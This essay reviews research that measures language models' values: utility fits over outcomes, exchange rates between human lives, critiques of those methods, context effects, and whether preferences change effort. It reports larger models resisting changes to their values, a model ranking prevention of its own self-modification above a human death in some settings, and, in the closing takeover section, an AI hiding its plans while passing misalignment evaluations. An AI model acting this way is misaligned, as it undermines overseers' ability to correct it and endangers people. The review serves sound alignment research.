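Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure the values models already have. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating Earth, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. Each model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question with the options in both orders.

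They then looked for a set of values that would explain the choices. In their model, the value of each outcome varies randomly around an average *μ*, with a spread *σ*, and the probability that an AI prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages are 1 apart and each *σ*² is 0.5, the AI chooses *x* about 84% of the time.

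This worked better in larger models. In the largest, preferences were circular in less than 1% of sampled triples, meaning that the AI preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Larger models also objected more to having their values changed, which matters if humans hope to correct them, but they were more averse to gaining power by force.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the value a model gave to saving *N* people of a certain kind:

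*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

By these curves, GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. It also seemed to value its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

The shape of the curve matters as well as the exchange rates. It has the same diminishing returns that made an AI generous to humans in the earlier comparison of preferences, but here they apply to the number of people. If an AI that had taken over valued survivors on such a curve, going from one person to 90,000 would be worth as much to it as going from 90,000 to 8 billion. It might therefore try hard to keep a small population alive and do much less for everyone else.

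Critics doubt that the numbers mean this much. One of them reran the published code with GPT-4o and noticed that the original question leaves out what happens to the people in the option the model rejects. When the critic added that those people die, the rate fell from 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life to 1.7. Between Christians and atheists, it fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The critic suggested that a model may treat the options as pieces of news. If someone in the United States survives malaria, that is good news about the person but bad news about malaria in the United States, so a model could rank it low without valuing American lives less. In a smaller test on GPT-4o-mini, well-being was worth much more when it went to "you" than when the question specified that "you" meant an AI, so the apparent selfishness may also be partly a misreading. One of the original authors replied that the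 models' values depend on circumstances, and that letting the models reason first brings the rates much closer to equality.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that models rated lives in different countries more uniformly when the scale had a neutral midpoint, and that a hierarchy appeared without it. Some of the ranking may therefore come from forcing a model to choose when it has little or no preference.

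*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's values depend on the job it is doing. Five models made the same choices either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, but for a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was about 2.5 times as high in one setting as in another. Rankings of world events, including nuclear war and mass extinction, were the most stable, while rankings of human lives and of the AI's own preservation shifted much more.

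In one comparison relevant to human survival and oversight, Claude Sonnet 4.6 weighed preventing a human death against preventing AI self-modification. In a school essay, it ranked preventing self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. In a video script it did so for two regions, and in the other three settings it never did. The model's training was identical each time, so even a precise measurement in one setting may be a poor guide to another.

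Preferences between lives may also have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that seven newer models make consistent choices between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities. They then asked the models to write essays, translations and other texts for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. If the preferences affected the models' effort, the texts written for preferred outcomes should have been better. Judges who didn't know the outcomes picked the text written for the preferred one 51% of the time, about the same as chance.

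The models could have written better, since urging them to try hard produced the better text 77% of the time. They also wrote somewhat worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they didn't completely ignore the consequences. The experiment doesn't rule out that a preference would matter in a more realistic situation, where the model could save people directly instead of impressing a sponsor. But a model's answers to questions about saving lives are weak evidence of what it would do to save them.

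### What carries over to a takeover

These results make it more believable that two AIs with almost the same training could treat people very differently. A small change can make a model better or worse, sometimes contrary to what one would expect from the data. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) notes that people often can't tell from reading a dataset whether it will make a model broadly misaligned, though having an AI rate the data can help predict this better than chance. So even if a small change in training would have saved everyone, developers might not have recognised it beforehand.

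The villainous persona in the insecure-code experiments also poses a different danger from Agent-4. It talks about enslaving people, whereas Agent-4 has almost no interest in what people want and hides its plans. Wang and colleagues counted answers as misaligned if they showed malice towards humans or promoted something illegal or unethical. An AI could therefore score zero for misalignment by giving polite, sensible answers, even if it would later kill everyone by covering the land with factories.

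No model in these experiments had real power over anyone, and most were far weaker than the best models today. In training, developers could describe the situation an AI would face after a takeover, but they could never safely demonstrate it. Baines and colleagues tested something similar on a small scale, using two charter rules that the models had read about but never had to follow in the later examples. Reading about the charter raised one model's compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53%, while the same model followed the rules in the examples almost perfectly. Telling an AI how to treat people after a takeover might similarly improve its behaviour but still leave it unreliable.

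The experiments also don't distinguish care for existing people from a preference for a world with certain numbers and kinds of people. In *Utility Engineering* and the studies that followed it, the outcomes concern only such numbers and kinds, such as one death prevented in a certain region. A model could rank all of these outcomes sensibly and still accept replacing those people with others. To test this, researchers could ask it to choose between a thousand living people who want to go on living and a thousand happier people who would take their place. They could then raise the number of replacements until its choice changed. This would roughly measure how much more the model values existing people than their replacements, though the result would probably depend on the wording of the question.
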